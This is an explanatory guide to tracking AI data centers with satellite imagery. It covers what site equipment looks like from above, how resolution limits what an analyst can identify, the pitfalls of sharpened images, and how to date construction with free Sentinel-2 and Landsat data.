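# Satellite imagery for tracking AI data centers: sources, resolution, timeliness and cost

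## What an AI data center looks like from above, and who is watching

An AI data center is a building or group of nearby buildings filled with chips specialized for AI, plus the power and cooling equipment the chips need. Companies train AI models there and run them for customers. The largest sites are among the biggest construction projects in the world. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometers, takes around two years to build and costs $32 billion, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. Construction on that scale is easy to see from orbit, so researchers, journalists, investors and governments use satellite images to follow it and to estimate each site's computing power.

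### The parts of a site

The data halls hold the computers. From above, they are the largest buildings on the site, usually with flat white or pale roofs. The computers sit in rows of racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10 kilowatts. This power density explains most of what an analyst can see outside the halls, because nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, and the machinery that removes it has to stand in the open air.

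Liquid cools the processors by running through metal plates attached to them, then passes the heat to a water circuit that leads out of the hall. Epoch AI describes two common ways to release this heat. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with fans that draw outside air across its coils. It looks like a long box with many small fans on top, and these chillers stand in rows beside the hall or on its roof. A water-cooled chiller, often indoors, moves the heat into a second water loop that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. A cooling tower has fewer but much larger fans than an air-cooled chiller.

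Backup generators keep the computers running if the main power supply fails. They are mostly diesel and sit in plain rectangular housings with no fans on top, lined up along the side of a hall. American air pollution law keeps them as backups because a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much heavier permitting, and generators big enough for a gigawatt site could reach that limit within hours.

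A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid so the site can use it. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and cables. In China, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may sit inside its own building, which makes it harder to recognize. Some sites also have their own power plant, usually a set of natural gas turbines. These are larger than the backup generators, and their exhaust stacks appear as circles from above. Stargate Abilene was planned with on-site gas turbines first and a grid connection later.

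No single feature is enough to identify a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a warehouse can have the same footprint and pale roof as a data hall, but can be distinguished by the trucks and loading docks along its edges. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore relies on a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. One exception is the standard Amazon Web Services building, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

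Telling an AI data center from any other data center is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as unlikely to distinguish them. That seems slightly too pessimistic for the newest sites, where the amount of cooling around a single hall is a clue, although the Amazon buildings show that this clue can fail. Analysts usually need evidence from a permit or a company statement as well.

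### Megawatts, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

The industry measures a data center by its electric power, because floor area is a poor guide when one rack can use ten times as much electricity as another. The usual units are the megawatt (MW), or one million watts, and the gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts. A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

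Two different figures go by the name of "power". IT power is the electric power available to the computing equipment alone: the chips, the servers that hold them, and the switches and other machines that connect the servers. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in the power supply. Analysts call the ratio between the two capacities the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness:

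total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for another value. The difference between IT power and total facility power matters because companies vary in which one they quote, according to the market intelligence firm Cleanview. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 1,000 MW of total facility power has about 714 MW for its computers. Both figures are maximums. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance.

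Power is only an indirect measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training, or about 1.98 quadrillion operations per second. To get a site's total in H100e, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides by that figure.

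Sites rank differently by power than by computing capacity. On Epoch AI's list, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e. Stargate Abilene has less power, 824 MW, but more computing capacity, 1,019,000 H100e. The difference is presumably due to the chips, since Amazon uses its own Trainium design. An outsider who knew both sites' power exactly but not which chips they used would rank their computing capacity in the wrong order.

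Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites cannot see chips through a roof, but holds that images can verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Cooling equipment has since turned out to be a usable measure of power, which weakens that part of Heim and Pilz's argument, but images still reveal little about the number or type of chips.

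### Why outsiders look from space

Operators cannot hide the size of a large AI data center by keeping its equipment indoors, because the cooling plant must release heat or water vapor to the atmosphere and is too big to fit under a roof.

The alternatives to satellite imagery are also poor. No complete public register of data centers exists. Some companies publish their own locations, and several directories compile others from permits and news reports, with uneven accuracy. In January 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, opened a free national atlas. Until then, such information had been largely confined to private datasets, according to PNNL's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026).

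Official statistics on energy use are even more limited. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. They cover 196 companies, each of which needs to report on only one data center. The agency has since told two senators that it plans a mandatory survey, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

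Companies' announcements can overstate how far construction has progressed. In April 2025 the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", though the metal framing visible from above was only nearing completion in August. Permits are more reliable than press releases, but they record what a developer intends to build, and plans change.

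### Kinds of image, and how to get one

Most of the images in this field are optical. The satellite records reflected sunlight, and the result looks like a photograph. Optical imagery needs daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images take more skill to read.

Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it might show whether a finished building is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises investors this information, often days or weeks before a public announcement, from images with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu sells those images, so this claim is not independent evidence.

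Drones with thermal cameras get much closer. *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* (Simon, 2026) used one over the partly built DataOne site in Vineland, New Jersey, and found at least 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running without a permit. But someone has to fly the drone from nearby, which rules it out for most sites abroad.

A buyer can get an existing satellite image from a supplier's archive or pay for a satellite to take a new image of a chosen place, which is called tasking. Only the archive can show what a site looked like last spring, so anyone reconstructing a building's history depends on what satellites happened to photograph at the time. Tasking is useful when the newest archive image is too old. Epoch AI does both, mostly through the company SkyWatch, which delivers images from satellite operators such as Airbus and Vantor. Epoch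 AI gets the rest of its images from free sources.

### Who is watching

Epoch AI runs the main public database of AI data centers. It opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* counted 96 sites in the database by mid-November 2026, of which 76 were at least partly running and 20 were still under construction. By the end of that month, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains that the group does this work because many people have no access to the extensive proprietary data that insiders have.

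The research firm SemiAnalysis sells data to some of those insiders. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* is a spreadsheet, updated quarterly, that covers more than 6,000 facilities. Cloud companies use it to watch their rivals, makers of chips and cooling equipment use it to plan where their products will go, and investors use it to check whether the promised megawatts are real.

Two other firms sell fresher observations. Cleanview checks new satellite images of American data center campuses every month and records when each building's foundations and steel start to go up. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* gives the reason for this work: "Companies announce far more than they build." SynMax, based in Houston, combines satellite images with thermal drone flights and reports weekly on more than 680 locations worldwide, according to Industrial Info Resources and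 SynMax. Its customers include energy traders, financial institutions, government agencies and defense organizations.

These totals count different things, so a list of 6,000 entries is not sixty times as complete as a list of 99. Epoch AI concentrates on large AI sites and counts a whole campus as one data center, using the rule of thumb that a campus's buildings lie less than 10 kilometers apart. SemiAnalysis counts facilities of many kinds, and Cleanview dates individual buildings.

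The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organization, instead wants to establish what images can and cannot verify, partly with future international agreements on AI in mind. Journalists use the same images for stories about land as well as computing. A Washington Post study, summarized in CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*, found that roughly 40 percent of today's largest American data centers stand on previously developed land and that the rest replaced farmland, shrubland and forest.

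Local campaigners want to know what is being built nearby and whether it is legal. In February 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, taught them to find out with free satellite images. The slides for its *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) explain a short program that downloads two images of the same six-kilometer square, taken a year apart, so that residents can see the change and show its scale to others.

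In the best-known local case, photographs from a specially commissioned airplane flight in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that the company by then had approval to keep.

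Governments have the largest stake in this monitoring but disclose the least about what they do. Much of the public discussion concerns treaties to limit AI development, under which each country would want to know whether the others were hiding data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both optical and infrared satellites as highly feasible tools, ready in less than a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious. It pairs satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, and warns that an underwater data center, or one otherwise hidden by people who keep secrets well, could escape detection through both satellites and open sources.

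## What each level of resolution shows

Resolution is the width of the ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means more detail. A pixel covers 100 square meters at 10 m resolution and a quarter of a square meter at 50 cm. Each pixel has a single color, which averages everything inside that square. Apollo Mapping, a company that resells satellite images, gives the example of a square that is half white sidewalk and half grass, which produces a greenish white pixel.

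Because of this averaging, an object smaller than a pixel can still show up, though identifying it is much harder than noticing it. The white lines in a parking lot are much narrower than 50 cm, but they lighten the dark pixels around them enough to be visible. They are easy to recognize because they are bright, straight and where one would expect them. A manhole cover on the same asphalt might also appear as a faint spot, but nobody could tell it from a bag left on the ground.

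### How many pixels an object needs

The best-known figures for how much detail an observer needs to make out an object come from John Johnson, who worked on military night-vision equipment in the 1950s. Johnson measured detail in cycles, each a light line next to a dark line, so one cycle takes at least two pixels. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the number of cycles that had to fit across an object for observers to succeed half the time: about 1 to detect that something was there, 4 to recognize its class (a tank or a jeep, say) and 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was, or roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. Johnson meant these as rough figures and knew they would change with contrast and viewing angle.

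Apollo Mapping's looser rule of thumb is that an object should cover about 10 pixels in total, which is three or four pixels across for a compact object.

A cooling-tower fan is a good test case. Epoch AI found fans 5.5 m in diameter at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Dividing the diameter by the resolution gives the number of pixels across:

- at 10 m, 5.5 / 10 = about half a pixel
- at 3 m, 5.5 / 3 = about 2 pixels
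- at 50 cm, 5.5 / 0.5 = 11 pixels
- at 30 cm, 5.5 / 0.3 = about 18 pixels

By Johnson's figures, an observer could start to recognize this fan at a resolution of about 70 cm. At 3 m, the fan would look like a dark spot at best.

The fans on an air-cooled chiller are much smaller. Trane (2026) lists chillers with 8 to 22 fans, each 95 cm in diameter. Greenheck's *AER Condenser*, a fan sold for data center cooling among other uses, comes in sizes from 51 to 91 cm. Trane's fan spans about 2 pixels at 50 cm resolution and 3 pixels at 30 cm, well below the 8 needed for recognition by Johnson's figures. It would cover Apollo Mapping's 10 pixels in area only at a resolution of about 27 cm or finer.

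Analysts can do somewhat better than this suggests because the fans appear as a regular grid of dark circles on top of a long box, in a row of identical boxes. This pattern helps analysts recognize the fans, as the rows of a parking lot help them recognize cars.

Counting the fans is harder than recognizing the pattern because each fan has to be distinguishable from the next. At 50 cm resolution, a fan and the narrow gap beside it together span about two pixels. That is the minimum for telling fans apart, and neighboring fans merge in the image if the pixel grid is poorly aligned with them.

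Measuring takes even more pixels. A one-pixel error changes the measured width of the Omaha fan by 18 percent at 1 m resolution, 9 percent at 50 cm and 5 percent at 30 cm. These errors matter because analysts use fan counts and diameters to estimate a site's power.

A large data center building is still easy to see at 10 m resolution if you know where to look. A hall of 100,000 square meters, the footprint that Khazna announced for its Ajman data center, fills about 1,000 pixels. If it were square, it would be about 32 pixels on each side, and around 125 pixels would lie along its edge. Those pixels could mix roof with ground, which would blur the outline.

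### From 10 meters to 30 centimeters

The table applies the same arithmetic to all three objects and lists the tasks that become possible at each step.

| Resolution | Pixels in a 100,000 m² hall | Pixels across a 5.5 m tower fan | Pixels across a 95 cm chiller fan | What an analyst can newly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | See land clearing, the rough outline of large buildings and the approximate date of roof completion |
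| 3 m | 11,000 | 1.8 | 0.3 | Draw building outlines more accurately; notice a possible substation as a gray patch |
| 1 m | 100,000 | 5.5 | 1 | Recognize an open-air substation; see rows of truck-sized equipment without being sure what it is |
| 50 cm | 400,000 | 11 | 1.9 | Recognize rows of generators, gas turbines, substation equipment and cooling towers; count large tower fans |
| 30 cm | 1.1 million | 18 | 3.2 | Determine the type of cooling in most cases; count chiller fans in a good image |
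| 15 cm | 4.4 million | 37 | 6.4 | Count chiller fans reliably |

The 10 m row has the most direct evidence. Epoch AI uses free 10 m images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to find when land clearing started at Stargate Abilene and when the roofs went on. The Federation of American Scientists used them at Ajman, where an image from October 14, 2024 shows the outline of the site and a dark line through it. Only a sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

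Software searching a whole region in these images has a much harder task than a person comparing two dates at a known address. In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to mark buildings around Warsaw in Sentinel-2 images and compared the results with official maps. They scored the overlap between the marked area and the true building area from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The median score was 0.49 to 0.53 in industrial and densely built districts, and 0.28 to 0.34 in suburbs and villages. Most of the false detections in the denser districts lay along building edges, as expected from the pixel arithmetic. But the software also missed parts of some large industrial halls with uniform roofs, so size alone does not guarantee detection.

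The 3 m and 1 m rows are based on older ratings for buildings and vehicles, with vehicles used as a proxy for generators and chillers. In *Resolution Comparison*, Pike (1997) rated 2.5 m images as marginal for identifying buildings and adequate for detecting vehicles, but not for recognizing them. Pike rated 1 m images as adequate for identifying buildings and recognizing vehicles, 50 cm images as marginal for identifying vehicles, and 25 cm images as more than adequate for that.

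SkyWatch is stricter. It lists large vehicles at 50 cm and cars only at 15 cm, and it doesn't mention buildings at 10 m. But SkyWatch sells images, so it has some reason to steer customers toward finer ones, and the results from Abilene and Ajman show that 10 m is more useful for tracking data centers than its list suggests.

The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 cm imagery sufficient for most features of a large data center, but says the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 cm. Epoch AI recommends 30 cm or finer for identifying cooling equipment. The two thresholds differ only on whether 30 cm itself is fine enough, and there is some doubt about this because a fan spans only three pixels at that resolution. Coarser, cheaper images are enough to show whether a building has a roof.

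### Recognizing each part

An analyst usually starts with the largest building and works outward. Offices and other support buildings are much smaller and tend to stand near the entrance or parking lot. Large operators reuse their designs, which makes their sites easier to recognize. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used standardized buildings and campus layouts to confirm sites in satellite and aerial images, though it notes that a listed address may belong to a different building on the same campus. Reused designs are especially helpful for identifying Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI recognized a group of these halls in Madison County, Mississippi, because they matched an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

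Cooling towers stand in square or rectangular clusters, and air-cooled chillers stand in long rows. At Stargate Abilene, each chiller has 24 fans, which may appear as dark holes when the image is not sharp enough to show the blades. The Colossus site in Memphis has both types of cooling equipment, so images of it make a good comparison for beginners.

Even a sharp image does not always show which type of cooling equipment a site uses. Epoch AI mistook the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The mistake came to light because that figure was far too high for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which do not cool by evaporating water. A higher resolution would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because the two machines look alike from above.

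Backup generators are narrower than chillers and evenly spaced, sometimes with an exhaust stack. Analysts usually distinguish them from chillers by their lack of fans, but at 1 m resolution each chiller fan is only about one pixel wide, and both machines can look like plain pale rectangles. An analyst then has to rely on shape and position, or find a permit that lists the generators.

At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists picked out not only the gas turbines' exhaust stacks but also their square gray air intake filters and structures shaped like mushroom caps. The turbines all face the same way. A site without turbines may get its electricity from a power plant elsewhere.

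The thin steel frames of an open-air substation can be harder to see than their shadows. A yard with the same frames but no transformers is probably a switchyard, which routes electricity without changing its voltage. A utility may have built either one for customers other than the data center next door.

Many substations in China and some in the Gulf are indoors, and the best clue to them is the cables coming out of the building. Next to the Ajman site, the local utility's power station is a rectangular building with a white roof, which a newcomer could easily mistake for a small data hall. An analyst who expects the gray slab of an American substation would conclude that such a site had no substation.

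Readers can practice reading these images on Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* page, which outlines the buildings, substation, on-site power, backup power and cooling equipment in different colors on one image. The page also points out colored traces on many of the fans, a sign that they were turning.

### Buildings that look similar

An analyst can tell most warehouses from data centers by their truck docks. Factories are harder to rule out because some also have substations and cooling towers, so the analyst has to judge whether the amount of equipment makes sense for the building.

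Cooling equipment alone is weak evidence of a data center, because many large buildings have it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But a data center with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips needs to get rid of about 10 MW of heat and can fit into about 2,000 square meters. An array of cooling towers next to a building that small would be very unusual.

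Cooling equipment is less useful for identifying smaller data centers. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, a site would typically use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of American commercial buildings, but those buildings hold 19 percent of the floor space. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container, with outdoor units much like ordinary air conditioning. Packaged air conditioning of that kind is on 43 percent of commercial buildings. A sharper image will show this equipment more clearly but won't make it easier to distinguish from the equipment on other buildings.

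The largest AI sites are among the easiest in this range because they have hundreds of megawatts of cooling, in rows that may run the length of every hall.

### Why an image can be worse than its stated resolution

The advertised resolution often assumes that the satellite is looking straight down. When it tilts to photograph a place off to the side, each pixel covers more ground. IKONOS, an early commercial satellite, had a resolution of 82 cm looking straight down and 1 m at a tilt of 30 degrees, according to Apollo Mapping. The supplier could resize both images to 80 cm pixels, but the tilted one was fuzzier. If a 30 cm image degraded in the same proportion, its true resolution would be about 37 cm, and a chiller fan would span 2.6 pixels instead of 3.2.

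Haze lowers the contrast between an object and its surroundings. Romaszewski and colleagues compared Sentinel-2 images with and without atmospheric correction. The correction raised the median score for February from 0.33 to 0.41 but lowered the December score from 0.22 to 0.17. December was the worst month in either case, and half of its images had snow on the ground. In August, the corrected images scored 0.43.

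Shadows are also longer in winter. When the sun is 25 degrees above the horizon, a hall 15 m tall casts a shadow 32 m long, enough to cover a whole row of chillers along its north wall.

How easily objects can be identified also depends on the analyst and the background. In one experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, individual success rates at recognizing letters and numbers ranged from 50 to 97 percent. In another, people identified vehicles more easily against foliage than against sand. White chillers on pale concrete are similarly hard to identify.

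Some analysts rate an image by what they can do with it, as in the civilian version of the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an image is at level 2 if an analyst can detect individual large buildings, such as factories, in a city. If haze, cloud or damage makes it unusable, it is at level 0, however small its pixels are.

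### Sharpened images

Some images have smaller pixels than the satellite recorded. Vantor makes its "15 cm HD" images from 30 cm originals, using a mathematical model that adds pixels (Vantor, 2020). It uses the same technology to offer a global map at "30 cm" (Vantor, 2025). The resolution that matters to an analyst is the native one, which is the pixel size the satellite recorded.

Formeller (2020), a product manager at the company when it was called Maxar, wrote in *Satellite Imagery* that native resolution limits what anyone can learn from an image, and that processing cannot create data that was never there. But Formeller also reported that volunteers looking for light poles had an error rate of 50 percent with the native images and 10 percent with the sharpened ones.

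The company was testing its own product, but the result is plausible. A light pole, like the lines in a parking lot, can leave a faint trace in the original pixels, and sharpening makes the trace easier to notice. Sharpening is less reliable for counting fans, because if two fans have blurred together in the original, any boundary the software draws between them is a guess.

Newer super-resolution methods use machine learning to predict additional pixels. According to the trade site Geoawesome, this does not technically improve the resolution of the captured data. Its article *Super-Resolution for Satellite Imagery Explained* tests a model, chosen for its highly realistic textures, on six images. That realism could mislead someone counting fans, because the software could draw a neat row with the wrong number of fans.

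A chiller fan that spans six pixels in a "15 cm" image made from a 30 cm original spanned only three pixels in the original. A "30 cm" image may contain even less detail, since Maxar also offered to make these from 50 cm originals, where the same fan spanned two pixels. Buyers who want to count fans should ask for the native resolution and the satellite's tilt before they pay.

True 15 cm images generally come from aircraft. Several of Epoch AI's clearest close-ups, including the Omaha cooling towers and the Abilene chillers, are from Vexcel, which photographs the ground from planes. Governments can refuse to let these planes fly over, so aerial photography is little help when a government does not want a site examined.

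At this resolution, an analyst who cannot count a chiller's fans may still be able to measure its length. Trane's standard units have two fans for each section of their length, from 8 fans on a four-section unit to 22 on an eleven-section unit. An analyst who knows the design can therefore make a reasonable estimate of the fan count from the length, but the method fails if the analyst misidentifies the manufacturer.

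## Free images: Copernicus, Landsat and online maps

Free images of data centers come mainly from public satellite programs and online maps. The public programs photograph almost all of the world's land every few days and publish each image with its date, but their pixels are at least 10 m wide. Online maps such as Google Earth often show details smaller than a meter, but the company that runs the map chooses the image and decides when to replace it, so users cannot control how old it is.

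### Sentinel-2

Copernicus is the European Union's Earth observation program, and Sentinel-2 is its set of optical satellites for imaging land. The European Space Agency (ESA) operates the satellites. Their cameras record 13 bands, each covering a range of wavelengths, according to ESA (2015). The blue, green and red bands, which make up an ordinary color image, have 10 m pixels, as does one near-infrared band. The other bands have 20 or 60 m pixels. Healthy plants reflect much more near-infrared light than bare soil does, so the near-infrared band makes land cleared for construction stand out from the fields around it.

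Each satellite routinely photographs land between 84 degrees north and 84 degrees south in strips 290 km wide, without anyone having to request an image of a particular place. An analyst who first hears of a site in December can therefore see what it looked like in March, whereas a commercial archive may have no image from that month because no customer ordered one.

One Sentinel-2 satellite passes over the same place on the equator every 10 days, and two satellites do so every 5 days, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide*. At mid-latitudes, where neighboring strips overlap, the interval is two to three days. Clouds can make the wait for a usable image much longer.

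As of early December 2026, three Sentinel-2 satellites are operating. Sentinel-2B and Sentinel-2C, launched in 2017 and 2024, provide the regular coverage. Sentinel-2A, launched in 2015, takes extra images on a limited schedule to preserve its health, according to a conference presentation by Gascon. ESA has promised these extra images until December 31, 2026 (*Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*). It has considered operating Sentinel-2A until the end of 2027, and has a fourth satellite, Sentinel-2D, in storage. Planning around two satellites is safer because Sentinel-2A can be unavailable. For example, ESA scheduled an eight-week break in its normal work in early 2026 (*Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2B Tandem Acquisitions*).

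New images usually go online within a day, which is soon enough for tracking a building that takes two years to finish. In early 2016, ESA put the average at five hours after capture. A later notice, ESA's *Sentinel-2 products publication back to nominal operations*, gives a normal delay of six to seven hours after ESA has generated the image file, and 12 to 27 hours during a storage fault. These figures are for older download sites. The current one also has occasional problems, such as a network failure on September 22, 2026 that slowed the arrival of new data.

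The current site is the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem. *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem establishes public cloud processing for earth observation data* (Kovács, Musial and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Access is free and open, and companies may build the images into commercial products. Anyone who publishes an image has to credit Copernicus but doesn't need to pay or ask permission. This makes Sentinel-2 especially convenient for journalists and campaigners, who usually want to publish the images as well as study them.

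The site also offers quarterly cloud-free mosaics, each assembled from the clear pixels of many images. They give a good overview of an unfamiliar area but are poor for dating construction, because neighboring pixels may come from different weeks.

### What radar and Landsat add

Sentinel-1, the Copernicus radar mission, is most useful when clouds hide a site for weeks. Sentinel-1C was launched in December 2024 and Sentinel-1D in November 2025. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* set June 29, 2026 as the last working day of the old Sentinel-1A. The remaining pair revisits a site every six days. In the main mode for imaging land, each measurement covers about 5 by 20 m, according to Kovács and colleagues. That is the same area as a Sentinel-2 pixel, but stretched in one direction.

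Radar responds to shape and material instead of color. Smooth, flat ground reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite and looks dark. A wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that reflects the pulse straight back, so a new building can appear as a bright patch on a formerly dim field. Steel frames also look bright, so radar can detect a hall before it has a roof. But so do stacks of steel, cranes and shipping containers, so a bright patch is good evidence that something large and angular has arrived but weaker evidence that walls are up.

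The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972, and their archive has been free since 2008. But *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics* warns that such free public data depend on continued political commitment. Landsat's color images have 30 m pixels, so a hall of 100,000 square meters fills about 110 of them, compared with 1,000 in a Sentinel-2 image.

Landsat therefore supplements Sentinel-2, providing extra dates when clouds have spoiled the Sentinel-2 images. Combining the two programs is intended to give an average of three days between images at the equator (ESA, 2015). Landsat's archive also goes back decades further, so it can show whether a site was previously a farm, a forest or an old factory. Landsat also has thermal bands, which may help show whether a large site is running.

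### Following one site in the Copernicus Browser

The Copernicus Browser is a free website for viewing all of these images without programming. Suppose an analyst has an address from a permit and wants to know when construction began and how far it has progressed.

The analyst should first enter the site's coordinates, which any online map will provide, and choose atmospherically corrected Sentinel-2 images in natural color. Sentinel Hub's *Sentinel-2 L2A* lists corrected images of the whole world from January 2017 onward, early enough for any recent AI data center. The analyst should zoom out until the view includes fixed landmarks, such as a highway junction, and keep the same view for every image.

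The next step is to set a loose cloud filter and look quickly at each image, which works better than a strict filter. The cloud percentage describes a whole image tile, which is about 110 km on each side, and Stargate Abilene takes up about 0.03 percent of a tile. A strict filter can therefore discard an image that is 60 percent cloudy but clear over the site, and keep one that is 5 percent cloudy with a cloud over the site.

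The analyst can then find when a roof appeared without opening every image. Two years of images at five-day intervals come to 146. If the first shows untouched land and the last shows a finished hall, the analyst can open the middle one, see which half contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. Finding the interval in which the roof appeared takes at most eight images, plus a few more because of clouds. This method only works for changes that do not reverse, so it is less reliable for parked equipment or standing water.

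Three events are worth marking, and they are not equally easy to see.

- Land clearing shows up as a large pale or brown area with straight edges. A plowed field can look the same, so it is worth checking the same month in earlier years and looking for new access roads, which farmers rarely build.
- The first walls are the hardest to date. A wall is far thinner than a 10 m pixel, and what the analyst actually sees is its shadow. In low winter sun, the shadow of a 15 m wall can be about three pixels long. When the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, the shadow is under 9 m, less than one pixel. Walls that go up in summer may therefore stay invisible until the roof goes on or the days get shorter, and a Sentinel-1 image is a useful check.
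- A finished roof is the clearest sign. The patchwork of soil, concrete and steel turns into an even, usually white rectangle. It says little about the equipment inside, which may take many more months to install.

For each event, the analyst should record the dates of the last clear image without the change and the first clear image with it. If the last image of bare concrete is from May 3 and the first image of a white roof is from May 28, the roof went on sometime in those 25 days. Reporting only the second date would suggest a later and more precise date than the evidence supports.

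The Browser can also overlay two images for comparison and export a series as an animation. Epoch AI's time-lapse of Stargate Abilene, made from Sentinel-2 images, is a good model. It's best to leave out cloudy frames and keep the date on the rest. An analyst can also share an image by direct link, so readers can open the same view and check the analyst's interpretation.

### The scripted route

Getting images by hand is tedious for anyone who follows many sites. The short program from the Center for Progressive Reform's February 2026 webinar automates this with R scripts that fetch Sentinel-2 images through Google Earth Engine, Google's online service for processing satellite data. R is a free programming language popular with statisticians.

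The user first registers a project with Earth Engine, runs a script that opens a Google sign-in page, and pastes the resulting code back into R. Then the user fills in a short list of settings. In the Center's example settings, these include:

- the five-digit code of the American county
- the coordinates at the center of the image
- the side of the square to download, 6 km
- the resolution, 10 m
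- a window of 30 days in which to find cloud-free images
- how far back the earlier image should go, 12 months

The script takes three to five minutes and produces two images and two files of information about them. These open in mapping software such as ArcGIS Pro, which needs a paid license, or QGIS, which is free.

The script takes longitude before latitude, while most online maps show latitude first, so it is easy to enter the coordinates in the wrong order. Swapping them in the example would move the site from North Carolina to Antarctica.

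The Center used the script on an Amazon project in Richmond County, North Carolina. The November 2024 image shows trees, and the November 2025 image shows bare ground where many of them stood. The pair is effective for a public meeting, but it only dates the clearing to within a year. The 30-day window adds some uncertainty, because the script may blend images from different days to remove clouds. An analyst would still need to go through the individual images to find the month or week of the clearing.

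The webinar also explained how to lay a developer's site plan over a satellite image. For the proposed Kingsboro data center, also in North Carolina, the presenter matched the plan to a highway, a property line, a creek and the plan's scale bar. The software then stretches the drawing until these features line up with the ground. Once construction starts, an analyst could use the same overlay to see which planned buildings exist, even in 10 m images, because the overlay already shows their outlines.

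Earth Engine is free for noncommercial and research use, which suited the Center as a nonprofit. An investor or a company would have to check whether it qualifies. The alternative is to request images directly from the Copernicus site, which can crop and process a small area before sending it. Kovács and colleagues report that, in a test on 193 square kilometers of German farmland, this reduced the download from 9.6 GB to about 30 MB and the time from 18 minutes to 5 seconds. Free accounts have usage limits, but checking a hundred data centers is a small job compared with the farm monitoring these tools were built for.

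### Sharp online maps

Google Earth, Google Maps and World Imagery, a map layer from the software company Esri, have much sharper images than Sentinel-2 in most places where companies build data centers. The sharpest images show generators, substations and cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses Google Earth alongside the images it buys.

Online maps combine satellite and aerial images from many dates. A seam between two images can run through the middle of a campus, with a finished hall on one side and an empty field on the other, although both halves look equally current. Users therefore need to check the date of the image at the exact spot, not the date of the map or the copyright notice.

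Users of online maps cannot freely choose the date of an image. Google Earth has a slider for older images, and Esri keeps earlier versions of its map in an archive called Wayback, but each contains only the images that the company selected. The dates in Wayback show when Esri released each version of the map, and the images may be much older.

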